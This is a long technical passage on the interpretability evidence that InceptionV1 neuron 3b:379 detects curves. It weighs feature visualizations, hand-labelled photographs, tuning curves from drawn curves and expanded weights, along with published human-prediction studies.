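These constructions show only what is possible, since nobody tampered with the network that the Circuits team studied. Geirhos's team also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. For each category, they compared the activations from the category's visualization with those from its photographs, layer by layer. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same category score 1 and two of different categories score 0. The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and in many of these layers the visualization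 was no more similar to its category's photographs than photographs of other categories were. The score rose only in the last third.

This is less damaging for 3b:379 than for a neuron that stands for a whole category. The test covered only visualizations of the last layer, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualization may differ from photographs in its low-level features. They did not run an equivalent test for 3b:379, which would compare how its visualization and photographs of curves activate conv2d2 and mixed3a.

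They also proved that knowing a function's extremes helps little in predicting its other values. Suppose someone knows only which images give a neuron its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. Guessing the midpoint for every other image gives an error of at most half the range. The theorem states that no method can guarantee a smaller error if the only other thing known is that the function is a neural network. For every such function, there is another with the same extremes for which the method is wrong by at least half the range on some image. No method can even guarantee that it will correctly identify whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

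For example, two neurons could both reach 100 for a perfect curve and 0 for a blank image. The first responds less as the curve flattens. The second does the same but also responds to every patch of fur with an activation of 60. Their visualizations could be identical, but testing them on a few photographs of dogs would distinguish them. The theorem covers every function a network could compute, including very contrived ones, so it doesn't imply that training often produces neurons like the second. Geirhos's team recommends using feature visualization to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it, and always together with other methods such as dataset examples. They add that someone could manipulate the dataset examples too.

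### The full range of responses to photographs

Because a neuron might behave quite differently below its maximum, the Circuits team also studied how 3b:379 responds to ImageNet photographs. Its average pre-activation of −200 and its 11% firing rate indicate that most photographs do not bring it close to firing. Above zero, its activations follow an exponential distribution, so each equal increase in activation reduces the number of cases by the same factor.

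Random samples of images from different parts of this distribution looked as follows.

| Pre-activation of 3b:379 | Typical images |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like the one in the feature visualization |
| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves: too flat, somewhat rotated or otherwise flawed |
| Near zero | Straight lines and images without arcs, and some curves rotated by about 45° |
| Strongly negative | Curves rotated by more than 45° |

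The response declines gradually as the curve gets worse, as expected of a curve detector but not of the hypothetical neuron that also responds to fur. The images that inhibit 3b:379 most are curves at the wrong orientation, so the neuron does more than detect that a curve is present. The ReLU removes these negative values before they reach later layers, so anyone who looked only at activations would miss the inhibition.

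A sample like this can reveal a common second stimulus but may miss a rare one. It also doesn't solve the problem of the clocks. Each image in the sample is a crop the size of the neuron's receptive field, and the neuron's response to it is a single number, so a viewer has to guess which part of the crop caused the response.

### Tracing a response to the layer below

Attribution replaces this guess with a calculation of each input's contribution, listing separately the products of activation and weight that make up the pre-activation. The example below uses invented numbers and only four inputs from mixed3a.

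| Neuron in mixed3a | Activation | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small curve, same orientation | 5 | +4 | +20 |
| Line along the curve | 3 | +2 | +6 |
| Small curve, opposite orientation | 2 | −6 | −12 |
| Color | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 14. With a bias of −8, the pre-activation is 6, so the curve detector fires. The color neuron is the most active of the four but contributes nothing. Without the first neuron, the pre-activation would be −14 and the curve detector would not fire.

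3b:379 has thousands of such products because it takes inputs from 256 maps at 25 positions. To make them readable, the Circuits team took the absolute value of each product (20, 6, 12 and 0 in the example) and optimized an image to excite the neurons of mixed3a in those proportions. The resulting image shows, in transparent gray, whatever influenced 3b:379 in that photograph. Because the absolute value removes the sign, the image includes things that lowered the activation as well as things that raised it.

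If 3b:379 detected clocks, the drawing for a photograph of a clock might include the hands and numerals. The team found that the drawings for photographs that strongly excite the neuron consist mainly of the curves in those photographs, and concluded that accidental correlations had not misled them. The drawings are better evidence of causality than a row of photographs because they are derived from the network's calculation on each image.

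The calculation is not quite exact for this neuron because it ignores the ReLU in the bottleneck between mixed3a and the curve detectors. The drawing also relies on feature visualizations of the mixed3a neurons, so it has the weaknesses of that method.

### Labels assigned without seeing the activations

All this evidence depends on someone deciding whether an image contains a curve, and a person who knows that the neuron fired may be inclined to see one. So Nick Cammarata, a member of the team, labeled more than 800 images without seeing the activations. The team had drawn the same number of images at random from each 100-unit band of activation, because a simple random sample would have contained almost no strong responses.

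Cammarata sorted images into four groups. A "curve" had to extend across most of the image and have an orientation similar to that of the curve in the neuron's feature visualization. An "imperfect curve" was similar but had at least one significant defect, such as being too flat or having an angle in the middle of the arc. An "opposing curve" differed by more than 45° from the neuron's preferred orientation, and an "unrelated" image had no curve.

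The four groups separated cleanly by activation, and curves produced the strongest responses. But many images that activated the neuron less strongly belonged to neither of the first two groups. For many of these, the attribution drawings showed faint curves that Cammarata had not noticed. After looking at hundreds of curves, he had started to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was real. The team suggested that the neuron detects curves better than a person does in such cases.

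Cammarata labeled the images without seeing the neuron's activations, so he could not adjust a label to fit the neuron's response to that image. He still knew the hypothesis and the visualization that defined what counted as a curve.

### How much the weak responses matter

A detector's precision is the share of its detections that are correct, and its recall is the share of real cases that it detects. The Circuits team did not publish a precision-recall curve from its hand labels because labeling errors would have largely determined the measured recall.

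Even a few labeling errors can greatly lower a detector's measured recall. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 images, 100 contain a clear curve, and a perfect detector fires strongly for exactly those. The person labeling the images labels all 100 curves correctly but also labels 1% of the other 9,900 images as curves. The detector appears to miss these 99 images, so its measured recall is 100 / 199, or about 50%, although its true recall is 100%.

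Simply counting images has the same weakness. On a plot of probability density, which shows how common each activation is, the strong responses of 3b:379 are too rare to be visible. Most of the images labeled as curves seem to lie where the neuron fires weakly or not at all, largely because nearly all images do. This plot alone therefore gives little evidence that 3b:379 is a curve detector.

The team preferred to weight each activation by its size. The expected value of the neuron is its average activation over the dataset, and an activation a that occurs with probability density p(a) contributes

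a · p(a)

to it. The reason for this weighting is that later layers multiply activations by weights and add them up, so one response of 200 affects them as much as four responses of 50. Zero activations contribute nothing, which removes the silent images that make recall so unreliable.

If a neuron's activations when it fires follow an exponential distribution with mean s, a share e^(−t/s) of them exceed a level t. These activations supply a share (1 + t/s) · e^(−t/s) of the expected value, so weighting by activation multiplies their share by 1 + t/s.

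| Activation above | Share of firing cases | Share of expected value |
|---|---|---|
| s | 37% | 74% |
| 2s | 14% | 41% |
| 3s | 5% | 20% |
| 5s | 0.7% | 4% |

By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the expected value of 3b:379. If the distribution is close to exponential, the strongest 5% of responses contribute only about 20% of the expected value, so at least 35 of the 55 percentage points come from more moderate responses.

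The team called the measure conservative because strong activations may matter out of proportion to their size. For example, InceptionV1 applies max pooling directly after mixed3b, so a weak response next to a strong one never reaches the following layer.

### The other 45%

The remaining 45% comes from images that Cammarata did not label as curves of the right orientation. The team considered this share consistent with a true curve detector and attributed it to labeling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. The afterimages and the faint curves in the attribution drawings support the labeling-error explanation.

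But attribution is weak evidence here, because a drawing can contain only patterns that mixed3a neurons detect, and it emphasizes patterns from neurons with large weights into 3b:379. Many mixed3a neurons detect small curves and lines. If a patch of fur weakly excited a small-curve neuron, the drawing would show a piece of curve whether or not the photograph contained one. A more independent test would be to erase the supposed faint curve from the photograph and see whether the activation drops, or to have several other people label the same crops.

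The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists agreement between people as a separate measure of how interpretable an explanation is. One way to calculate it is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The score for agreement between labelers is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Only one person labeled the images, so there were no other labels to compare, and the size of the labeling error is unknown.

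The choice of groups may explain another part of the 45%. A straight edge contains no curve, so it counts as an unrelated image under the group definitions. But the team regards weak responses to edges and angles as a by-product of how the network computes curves. If so, such an image is neither a labeling error nor a sign of a second function. A separate group for edges and angles would have shown how much of the 45% they account for.

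The 45% would refute the claim that 3b:379 has a single meaning only if a substantial part of it came from one recognizable kind of image, such as fur. Unrelated images would look more like noise. The published figure doesn't distinguish these cases because it groups together everything without a curve, so it is compatible with a single meaning but is weak evidence for it. The strong responses are better evidence because they were almost entirely to curves.

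### Can people predict a neuron from its pictures?

A person who understands what a neuron detects should be able to predict its response to a new image. Borowski and colleagues tested whether people could make such predictions for neurons in InceptionV1, using the same visualization method as the Circuits team. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a neuron and nine that strongly inhibited it, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. Guessing would be right half the time.

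The ten participants in the first experiment, all familiar with neural networks, chose correctly in 82% of cases after seeing optimized images and in 92% after seeing photographs. They were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. With no examples, their accuracy was close to 50%. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than laypeople. With only one example, accuracy was 65% for an optimized image and 73% for a photograph. Neurons that the researchers had picked by hand as easy to interpret gave slightly better results than random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

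The pictures carry information, although the optimized ones carry less than their popularity suggests. However, the experiment made the choice as easy as possible, because one of the new photographs was among the 20 out of 50,000 that activated the neuron least, and the other ranked around 100th from the top in activation.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested the claim that optimized images reveal what causes a neuron to activate. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a neuron and covered a different 90 × 90 pixel square in each with the average color of the pixels underneath. Participants had to say which copy would excite the neuron more. They were right in 67% of cases with optimized images and in 66–67% with the alternatives, including ordinary photographs. Without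 any examples, they were right in 60%. Always choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible would have scored 63%. Participants often disagreed about which part of an image mattered, with a kappa of at most 0.40 between them.

These results are about typical neurons and provide little direct evidence about curve detectors. The main trials of the 2021 study used neurons from the 3×3 and pooling branches of each layer, whereas all the curve detectors of mixed3b are in the 5×5 branch. The first experiment by Borowski's team included five neurons from mixed3b, but not 3b:379. Both studies also averaged each neuron's activation over the whole photograph, while the Circuits team used its activation for a single crop. A square 90 pixels wide is about as large as the entire receptive field of a mixed3b neuron, so it could cover a clock but could not separate the rim from the numerals.

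A larger study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), did test less extreme images. It collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 neurons in nine networks. With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. The researchers then repeated the test on two of the networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on image captions. The examples stayed the same, but the new photographs came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the neuron's activations instead of the very top.

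Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and it fell almost to chance when the examples were optimized images. Neurons that were easy to predict at the extreme were not necessarily easy to predict below it. This harder test did not include InceptionV1, but the result is a good reason to distrust labels based only on the strongest responses, as most in the catalogue are. For 3b:379, the samples and hand labels at least address this problem because they cover the whole activation range.

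Newer work has tried to make such tests cheaper. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar the new photographs look to the examples. Its scores for individual neurons correlated at 0.80 with people's scores, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. The program also picked out the 42 easiest and 42 hardest of the untested neurons in InceptionV1, and tests with new participants confirmed the difference. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduces an automatic score for whether a neuron's example images contain several distinct meanings. Both methods depend on the examples they receive, so a neuron with a weak second function can still get an excellent score if all the examples come from the top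 of its activation range.

The two-choice test also has a flaw, because participants can use the examples of what a neuron does not respond to and rule out the wrong photograph. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly exciting examples with photographs from the middle of a neuron's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Participants should then have been right half the time, but for ResNet-50 they were right 60.0% of the time. Some of the success in the earlier experiments may also have come from ruling out the wrong photograph, though Colin and colleagues did not measure the effect for InceptionV1.

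They proposed two other tasks: clicking on the place in a new photograph where a feature is active, and describing the feature in words. The first would suit 3b:379 well, because someone who thought it detected clocks might click on the numerals instead of the rim. So far the researchers have applied the tasks only to features that sparse autoencoders found in six newer networks, all vision transformers. Participants were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, which scored lowest of the six on locating features and on agreement between descriptions.

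## Evidence from drawn curves and tuning curves

Photographs show what excites 3b:379 in practice, but two photographs of curves differ in many ways besides the curve's orientation and radius, and any of these could explain a difference in the neuron's response. An experimenter who draws the curves can change the orientation, radius or color while keeping the other two fixed. The Circuits team used such drawings mainly to test whether the neurons respond to curves in general.

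### A method from visual neuroscience

A tuning curve plots a neuron's response as one property of the stimulus varies. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes tuning curves as standard in neuroscience and applies the method to fine and coarse textures. The Circuits team modeled its drawn curves on experiments with curve-detecting neurons in animals.

In one such experiment, described in *Shape Representation in Area V4*, Pasupathy and Connor (2001) recorded 109 cells in V4, an intermediate stage of the monkey's visual pathway. They combined sharp points, bulges and hollows into 366 closed shapes, and showed each one for half a second, usually five times, while the monkey looked at a white spot. One cell responded strongly to crescents, triangles, teardrops and four-pronged shapes that had little in common except that they all jutted out at the bottom left. Because this feature appeared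 in many different shapes, Pasupathy and Connor could separate its effect from that of the rest of the shape.

They summarized each cell with a bell-shaped function. If part of a shape's boundary has the properties X₁, X₂ and so on, the predicted response to that part is

r = k · Π exp(−(Xᵢ − μᵢ)² / 2σᵢ²)

Π multiplies the terms for all the properties, μᵢ is the cell's preferred value of property i, σᵢ sets how quickly the response falls as the property moves away from that value, and k is the maximum response. The predicted response to a whole shape is the largest of the values for its parts. Two properties, curvature and angular position around the shape's center, were enough to describe the tuning.

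The method is easier to use on an artificial network than on brain cells, whose responses vary from trial to trial. A network always responds the same way to the same image, so each drawing needs to be shown only once. However, a network trained on photographs might hardly respond to drawings. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, checked this by showing 362 shapes from the V4 study to AlexNet, an earlier image classifier. In the convolutional layers, the range of responses to the shapes was on average at least as wide as the range for photographs. In the layers near the output, it was only a third to a half as wide. If InceptionV1 is similar, drawings are a reasonable way to test a layer as early as mixed3b.

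Pospisil and colleagues also tested a copy of AlexNet with random weights. The bell-shaped model's predictions correlated above 0.5 with the responses of about 14% of the units in this untrained network, though none fit as well as the best units in the trained one. A tuning curve that roughly fits a simple description is therefore weak evidence of a learned detector, since this can happen without training. A very close fit is much better evidence.

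### Rotating photographs

Before testing drawn curves, the Circuits team rotated natural images that excite curve detectors and recorded how the whole family responded. A joint tuning curve plots these responses on the same axis. Each neuron's response forms a bell-shaped bump around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron stops firing, another starts.

As a photograph rotates, one curve detector's response fades and another with a neighboring preferred orientation starts responding. Rotation doesn't change the photograph's colors, textures or objects, so a neuron that responded to a clock's gold paint would keep firing. The change in which neuron responds is therefore good evidence that the neurons detect rotated versions of one pattern. The experiment can't show that the pattern is only the curve, because the marks on a clock's rim turn with the rim. It also doesn't vary the curve's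 radius.

Because neighboring tuning curves overlap, later layers can distinguish orientations that fall between the detectors' preferred ones. Suppose ten detectors are evenly spaced, 36° apart, and each has a bell-shaped tuning curve with σ = 20°. A curve halfway between two preferred orientations excites both detectors to 67% of their maximum. If the curve turns slightly towards one of them, that detector's response rises and the other's falls, so the ratio between the two indicates the orientation. If one detector were missing, a curve in the middle of the gap would excite the nearest two to only 20% of their maximum.

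### Drawn curves and the triangle of responses

The team then wrote a program that draws a curve with any chosen orientation and curvature. They plotted a neuron's responses as a heatmap, with orientation on the horizontal axis, radius on the vertical axis, and color showing response strength. *Curve Circuits* (2021) later used similar drawings to compare these neurons with a hand-built copy.

The best simple drawings produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average, and their orientation and curvature resembled those in the neuron's feature visualization. In a neuron like 3b:379, which fires in 11% of cases with exponentially distributed activations, a response this strong would occur at roughly one in 570,000 positions in natural photographs, if the standard deviation refers to activations after the ReLU. Only the order of magnitude is meaningful, because the estimate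 assumes that the distribution keeps its shape far into the tail.

A neuron's responses to drawn curves are strong evidence that the curves themselves excite it, because the drawings contain no clocks or wheels. But the drawings are unlike anything in the training set, so the height of the tuning curve's peak is weak evidence of how strongly curves in photographs excite the neuron.

The strong responses on the heatmap form a triangle, which is narrow for nearly straight curves and wide for tight ones. The team attributed this shape to the range of directions each curve covers. A straight line runs in one direction, a tight arc passes through many, and a full circle passes through all of them. A tight arc can therefore be rotated further from the neuron's preferred orientation and still contain a stretch that matches it.

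For an arc of length L and radius r, the range of directions is L / r in radians. If the neuron also tolerates a mismatch of w on either side, it responds over a range of

L / r + 2w

The table shows this for an invented neuron with a tolerance of 20° on either side and arcs 40 pixels long.

| Radius of the arc | Directions within the arc | Range of orientations that excite the neuron |
|---|---|---|
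| 20 pixels | 115° | 155° |
| 40 pixels | 57° | 97° |
| 80 pixels | 29° | 69° |
| 160 pixels | 14° | 54° |
| Straight line | 0° | 40° |

The range grows in proportion to the curvature, 1 / r, so a heatmap with curvature on the vertical axis has straight sides. The formula describes where the neuron responds but not how strongly. A real curve detector responds only partially to a straight edge, and only within a narrow band of orientations.

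Because of this geometry, the neuron's selectivity for orientation depends on the radius of the test curve, so it has no single value. A wide range of orientations at the bottom of the triangle therefore doesn't mean that the neuron is unselective.

The team also filled in the drawn shapes and changed their colors. Neither change affected the neurons' responses much, which confirmed what the photographs had suggested. A thin line has an edge on both sides and the boundary of a filled shape has only one, so a neuron that responded only to thin lines would not have responded to the filled shapes. Color has some effect, however, since the team interpreted the opposite hues in the neurons' feature visualizations as a preference for a change of color at the boundary.

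### Angles, and shapes between an angle and a curve

A neuron that responds to curves of almost any radius, and a little even to straight edges, might respond to any shape with a line at the right orientation. The team couldn't draw every possible shape, so they chose angles as a test case, which have two straight arms at different orientations but no curve between them.

On the heatmap for angles, the responses form two lines that touch at one point, where the response is strongest. Suppose the two arms tilt away from a straight line by an angle δ, one in each direction. If the whole figure has orientation θ, its arms run at θ − δ and θ + δ. For a neuron whose preferred curve has a tangent at θ₀, an arm lies along that tangent when

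θ = θ₀ + δ or θ = θ₀ − δ

For a sharp bend with δ = 40°, these two orientations are 80° apart, so only one arm matches at a time. For a shallow bend with δ = 10°, they are only 20° apart, so both arms fall within the neuron's tolerance at once. The figure looks much like a gentle curve, and the two lines on the heatmap meet. The heatmap also shows weaker responses on the right, which the team attributed to an arm again matching the tangent, but with the inhibitory half of the angle facing outward.

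The two lines are in effect the sides of the triangle, because an angle contains only the directions of its two arms. An arc fills the triangle because it also contains all the directions in between.

The team confirmed this with a series of shapes that gradually changed from angles into curves. With each rounder shape, the strongest response increased and the space between the two lines filled in further. This is the best evidence in the set that curvature itself matters, because rounding off the corner would have made little difference if the neuron needed only a line along the preferred tangent. The series does not cover other shapes that contain the right directions, such as a wavy line or separate dashes arranged in an arc.

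### Thin streaks and fragile responses

Thin streaks run through the triangles. Across a streak, a barely visible change in orientation or curvature shifts the response by several standard deviations. The team called the curve detectors fragile and found the same problem in other families, as early as the Gabor family in conv2d1.

A shift of several standard deviations is large compared with the neuron's normal activity. Under the same exponential assumption as before, the neuron's average response when it fires is only about two standard deviations above its overall average. A drop of five standard deviations would be modest near the peak of 24, but it could stop the neuron from firing when the curve is less than ideal.

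The streaks weaken the generality claim but don't refute it. The drawings on either side of a streak look almost the same as those on it, so the streaks don't form a describable class of exceptions. It is still reasonable to say that the neuron responds, on average, to curves near its preferred orientation over a wide range of radii, but not that it responds strongly to every such curve. A clean curve in an image therefore doesn't guarantee that the neuron fired, and an attacker may be able to suppress the response with a tiny change.

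The pixel grid may explain some of the streaks. The first layer of InceptionV1 computes its values at every second pixel, and pooling then reduces the resolution further. When a thin line with hard edges moves by a fraction of a pixel, it covers different pixels, and this may change which early neurons respond. Repeating the experiment with thicker or slightly blurred lines would show whether the streaks depend on how the lines are drawn. If the streaks disappeared, the fragility would matter less for photographs, where most edges are softer.

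A heatmap also covers very few of the possible changes to an image. A patch 91 pixels across, the maximum receptive field in mixed3b, contains 91 × 91 × 3 = 24,843 color values, while the drawings vary along two dimensions. *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream* (Wang and Ponce, 2022) describes the tuning curves of brain cells as slices through a higher-dimensional landscape. The Circuits team expected the full space of pixels to contain worse weaknesses than the streaks. Because the drawings vary so little, they also provide almost no evidence that the neurons detect only curves. A neuron that detects both curves and fur could produce the same heatmap, since none of the drawings contain fur.

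### Curve neurons in four consecutive layers

Heatmaps take up a lot of space, so the team introduced radial tuning curves to compare whole families. In these plots, the direction from the center shows the orientation of the drawn curve, and the distance from the center shows the strength of the response. A neuron with a single preferred orientation produces one lobe, and a complete family produces a ring of lobes. The team found curve neurons in four consecutive layers.

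| Layer | Curve neurons | Responses around the circle |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 | Concentric curves and combed edges | One main range and a weak echo 180° away |
| mixed3a | Early curve detectors | One main range and an echo |
| mixed3b | The ten curve detectors | One range without an echo |
| mixed4a | Several, often better described as detectors of objects | Varied; 4a:406 responds at three angles |

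The concentric-curve neurons in conv2d2 prefer several small curves at the same orientation, nested with increasing radii. The team thought these neurons help later curve detectors tolerate many radii, because each one already responds to more than one radius. The combed edges respond to a line with shorter lines sticking out at right angles. The team counted them as curve detectors because they also respond to curves. Later curve detectors use them as inputs, which may partly explain why those detectors respond slightly to lines perpendicular to the curve.

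An echo is a neuron's weak response to its preferred curve rotated by 180 degrees. The rotated curve has the same tangent in the middle as the original but bends in the opposite direction. A straight line looks the same after this rotation, so we would expect an echo from a neuron that responds mainly to the line and only partly to the bend.

Small receptive fields are one plausible reason for the echoes in conv2d2. Its neurons have receptive fields 19 pixels across, and an arc with a radius of 40 pixels departs from a straight line by only about one pixel over that distance. In mixed3a, the receptive field can be 59 pixels across, and the same arc departs by 13 pixels, enough to distinguish it easily from a line. The echoes are still present in mixed3a, so a larger receptive field alone doesn't remove them. The ten neurons of mixed3b must therefore do more than pass on the output of the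 curve detectors in mixed3a.

In mixed4a, drawn curves can be misleading. The radial tuning curve of 4a:406 makes it look like a detector for upward-facing curves, with a confusing secondary response at two other angles. In dataset examples, however, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, so the team considered it a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions. A tilted circle appears in a photograph as an ellipse, which has long shallow arcs and two tight bends. This may be why drawings of simple curves excite the neuron at several angles.

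From the drawings alone, someone might have classified 4a:406 as a curve detector with several meanings. The photographs suggest a single meaning that the drawings didn't include. The team used this neuron as an example of how subjective such descriptions can be, because mixed4a lies at the transition between abstract shapes and objects. The opposite mistake is possible in mixed3b, where a clean response to drawings shows only that the neuron responds consistently to these shapes.

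### Gaps and double curve detectors

The radial tuning curve for mixed3b has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, where none of the ten detectors peaks. These gaps weaken the claim that the family covers every orientation. The joint tuning curve from rotated photographs suggested complete coverage, so how serious the gaps are depends partly on how strong a response counts as coverage. In the invented example of ten detectors with one missing, the neighbors still respond at 20% of their maximum in the middle of the gap. Later layers might use such a weak response, but they would have difficulty telling a good curve in the gap from a poor curve elsewhere.

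The team explained that mixed3b also contains double curve detectors, which each respond to curves at two quite different orientations and help fill the gaps. But the family then covers more orientations only by including neurons that respond to two different curves. Without them, the ten remaining neurons can each have one meaning, but the family is incomplete.

Whether a double curve detector has two meanings depends on how one describes its stimuli. Both are curves, but they differ in orientation, the property that distinguishes members of this family. Calling the neuron multifaceted, like the neuron that responds to dog heads facing either way, therefore doesn't fit very well. Its activation alone doesn't show which of the two curves is present, so a later layer would need input from other neurons to distinguish them.

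Another possibility is that these neurons detect a single shape that contains both curves. Comparing a neuron's responses to drawings of each curve alone and of both together could test this. A neuron that fired strongly only when both curves were present would be detecting their combination, while one that fired strongly for either curve alone would be closer to having two meanings. Superposition would be a natural explanation for the second result, since the network would be using one neuron to help represent two features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) later found learned features at several of the missing orientations and partly separated one double curve detector into its two curves.

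### Searching for tuning properties automatically

In all these experiments, people chose in advance which properties to vary. Dey and colleagues instead automatically searched the activations of the first two layers for such properties. They called them tuning dimensions, a neuroscience term for stimulus properties that account for much of the variation in a group of neurons' responses. They cited curve orientation as one that the Circuits team had found by hand.

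To make the row of pictures for a direction, they took 32 evenly spaced points between the lowest and highest values observed along it. For each point, they optimized an image to produce activations in the same proportions everywhere:

I* = argmax over I of the average of cos(a, a′(x, y)) over all positions

Here a is the list of activations at the chosen point, and a′(x, y) is the list that image I produces at position (x, y). A person needs about two minutes to decide what changes along one row.

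In conv2d0, the first direction found by independent component analysis produced vertical stripes that became finer along the row. Dark-to-light edges turned into light-to-dark ones along the sixth direction. Principal component analysis did less well in that layer, missing both stripe frequency and green-red contrast. Two other methods found none of the three known properties in an artificial bank of Gabor filters.

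The method would need at least two directions to describe the full circle of orientations, because a single direction runs between two ends. For example, four curve detectors might prefer 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, each with an activation of 1 at its preferred orientation and 0 at the other three. As a curve turns, the activations pass through (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), then return to the start. A direction that subtracts the third neuron's activation from the first's distinguishes 0° from 180° but gives zero for both 90° and 270°. The artificial filters of Dey's team covered only angles from 0° to 90°, so their test did not include this problem.

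The group later argued against using neurons as the unit of explanation at all. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared the neurons of AlexNet with its principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. In the first fully connected layer, 42 components accounted for 80% of the variance, compared with 2,782 neurons. Components have an advantage in this comparison because the method chooses them to capture as much variance as possible, so the other results are more informative. In most layers, removing the largest components reduced accuracy more than removing the most variable neurons. The researchers also showed 22 people two versions of a row of pictures, one of them shuffled, and asked which one changed coherently. On average, participants did better with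 components than with neurons in every layer. The group compared components with neurons only in AlexNet, so the results don't show that components would describe InceptionV1's curve detectors better than the neurons do.

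## Evidence from the weights between neuron families

Testing a neuron with photographs and drawings shows only how it responds to those images. The network applies the same weights to every image, so if a neuron has a second function, some combination of its incoming weights must produce it. Researchers can therefore also look for a second function in the weights.

### Weights as small maps

A 5×5 filter has 25 weights between a neuron and any one neuron in the layer below, one for each relative position. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) draw these weights as a small square map in *Visualizing Weights*, with one color for positive weights and another for negative ones. Activity in the lower neuron excites the upper one (raises its pre-activation) where the weight is positive, and inhibits it (lowers its pre-activation) where the weight is negative.

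A map like this is easy to interpret in conv2d0, because the inputs are pixels. In deeper layers, as Olah points out in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the weights between two neurons make sense only to someone who already understands what both neurons detect. Evidence from weights therefore depends on neuron labels, which come mostly from pictures and partly from the weights themselves.

For a neuron behind a bottleneck, the map shows the product of the two sets of weights. For an input neuron a, an output neuron b and an offset (i, j), this product is the expanded weight

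W(a→b; i, j) = Σₖ V(a→k) · U(k→b; i, j)

where k runs over the bottleneck neurons, V contains the weights into the bottleneck and U the weights out of it. Suppose a has weights of 2 and 1 to two bottleneck neurons, which have weights of 3 and −4 to b. The expanded weight is 2 · 3 + 1 · (−4) = 2, so a appears to excite b slightly.

Voss's team skips the bottleneck because its neurons are often polysemantic, which is unsurprising since 32 of them must carry information from 256 maps. The team computes expanded weights as gradients. It removes each non-linear step or replaces it with the closest linear one, then calculates how a neuron after the bottleneck changes when a neuron before it changes. The same procedure can span several layers.

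### What the multiplication leaves out

The ReLU in the bottleneck can change the sign of a connection. In the example above, the expanded weight from a to b is 2. But if the rest of the image keeps the second bottleneck neuron far below zero, only the first path works, and a excites b with a strength of 6. If the first bottleneck neuron is off instead, a inhibits b with a strength of 4.

*Visualizing Weights* reports an example of this cancellation in the boundary detector 3b:345, which uses high-low frequency detectors that face opposite ways. The texture neuron conv2d2:89 strongly excites some of these detectors and strongly inhibits others. The two effects cancel in the expanded weights, so conv2d2:89 appears to have no effect on 3b:345 even though it influences it considerably. Calculating the gradient for a single image avoids the cancellation, but the result applies only to that image.

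Expanded weights also omit normalization, which rescales each value according to the activity of other neurons at the same position. Gorton found that a widely used copy of InceptionV1 normalized values slightly differently from the original and that this significantly changed the network's behavior, even though a map of the weights would look the same in both versions.

The weights also don't include how strongly each neuron typically activates. A neuron with a weight of 5 whose activation rarely exceeds 0.1 rarely contributes more than 0.5, while a neuron with a weight of 1 whose activation often reaches 10 often contributes 10.

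Some expanded weights may serve no purpose. Between mixed3a and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b there are 256 × 96 × 25 = 614,400 expanded weights, but the network stores only 84,992 weights for this branch. Training therefore can't set every expanded weight separately, and some may be large only because two connections share the same bottleneck neurons. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls such by-products interference weights. The paper compares two small models, trained from different random seeds, that squeeze 100 features through 20 dimensions. The useful weights were consistently positive in both models, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more elaborate model, the two kinds of weight overlapped in size, so discarding small weights would not separate them. The paper describes these results as preliminary.

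*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) reports the same problem in a trained network. The largest multiplied weight from the word fragment "IN" favored "utions" as the next fragment, although it never follows "IN" in the training text. Elsewhere in the model, the largest weights were useful and easy to interpret. Removing the 70% of multiplied weights with the least effect on the output increased the model's loss by only about 0.01, compared with a final training loss of about 3.3. Language models have a different architecture, but InceptionV1's bottlenecks also force many connections through a narrow layer. A single large expanded weight is therefore weak evidence of a function, much weaker than a pattern that recurs across a whole family.

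### Equivariance and the symmetry of weights

A function f is equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as transforming its output:

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

For a family of ten evenly spaced curve detectors, x is an image, f(x) is the list of their activations at one position, and g is a 36° rotation around that position. Applying g to x moves each activation one place along the list.

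A rotation could in principle mix the activations instead of reordering them, but the ReLU makes this difficult. In *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, Bökman and Kahl (2023) use a lemma that if invertible matrices A and B satisfy ReLU(Ax) = B · ReLU(x) for every x, then A and B are the same matrix, which can only reorder values and multiply them by positive numbers. Replacing two values with their sum and difference, for example, gives different results before and after the ReLU. Doing it first turns (1, −1) into (0, 2), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying the ReLU first gives (1, 0), whose sum and difference are (1, 1). If every layer of a ReLU network is exactly equivariant, its neurons must therefore form families of copies.

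The weights between two such families should follow a simple rule. If T is the transformation that turns one member of a family into another, then

W(a→b) = W(T(a)→T(b))

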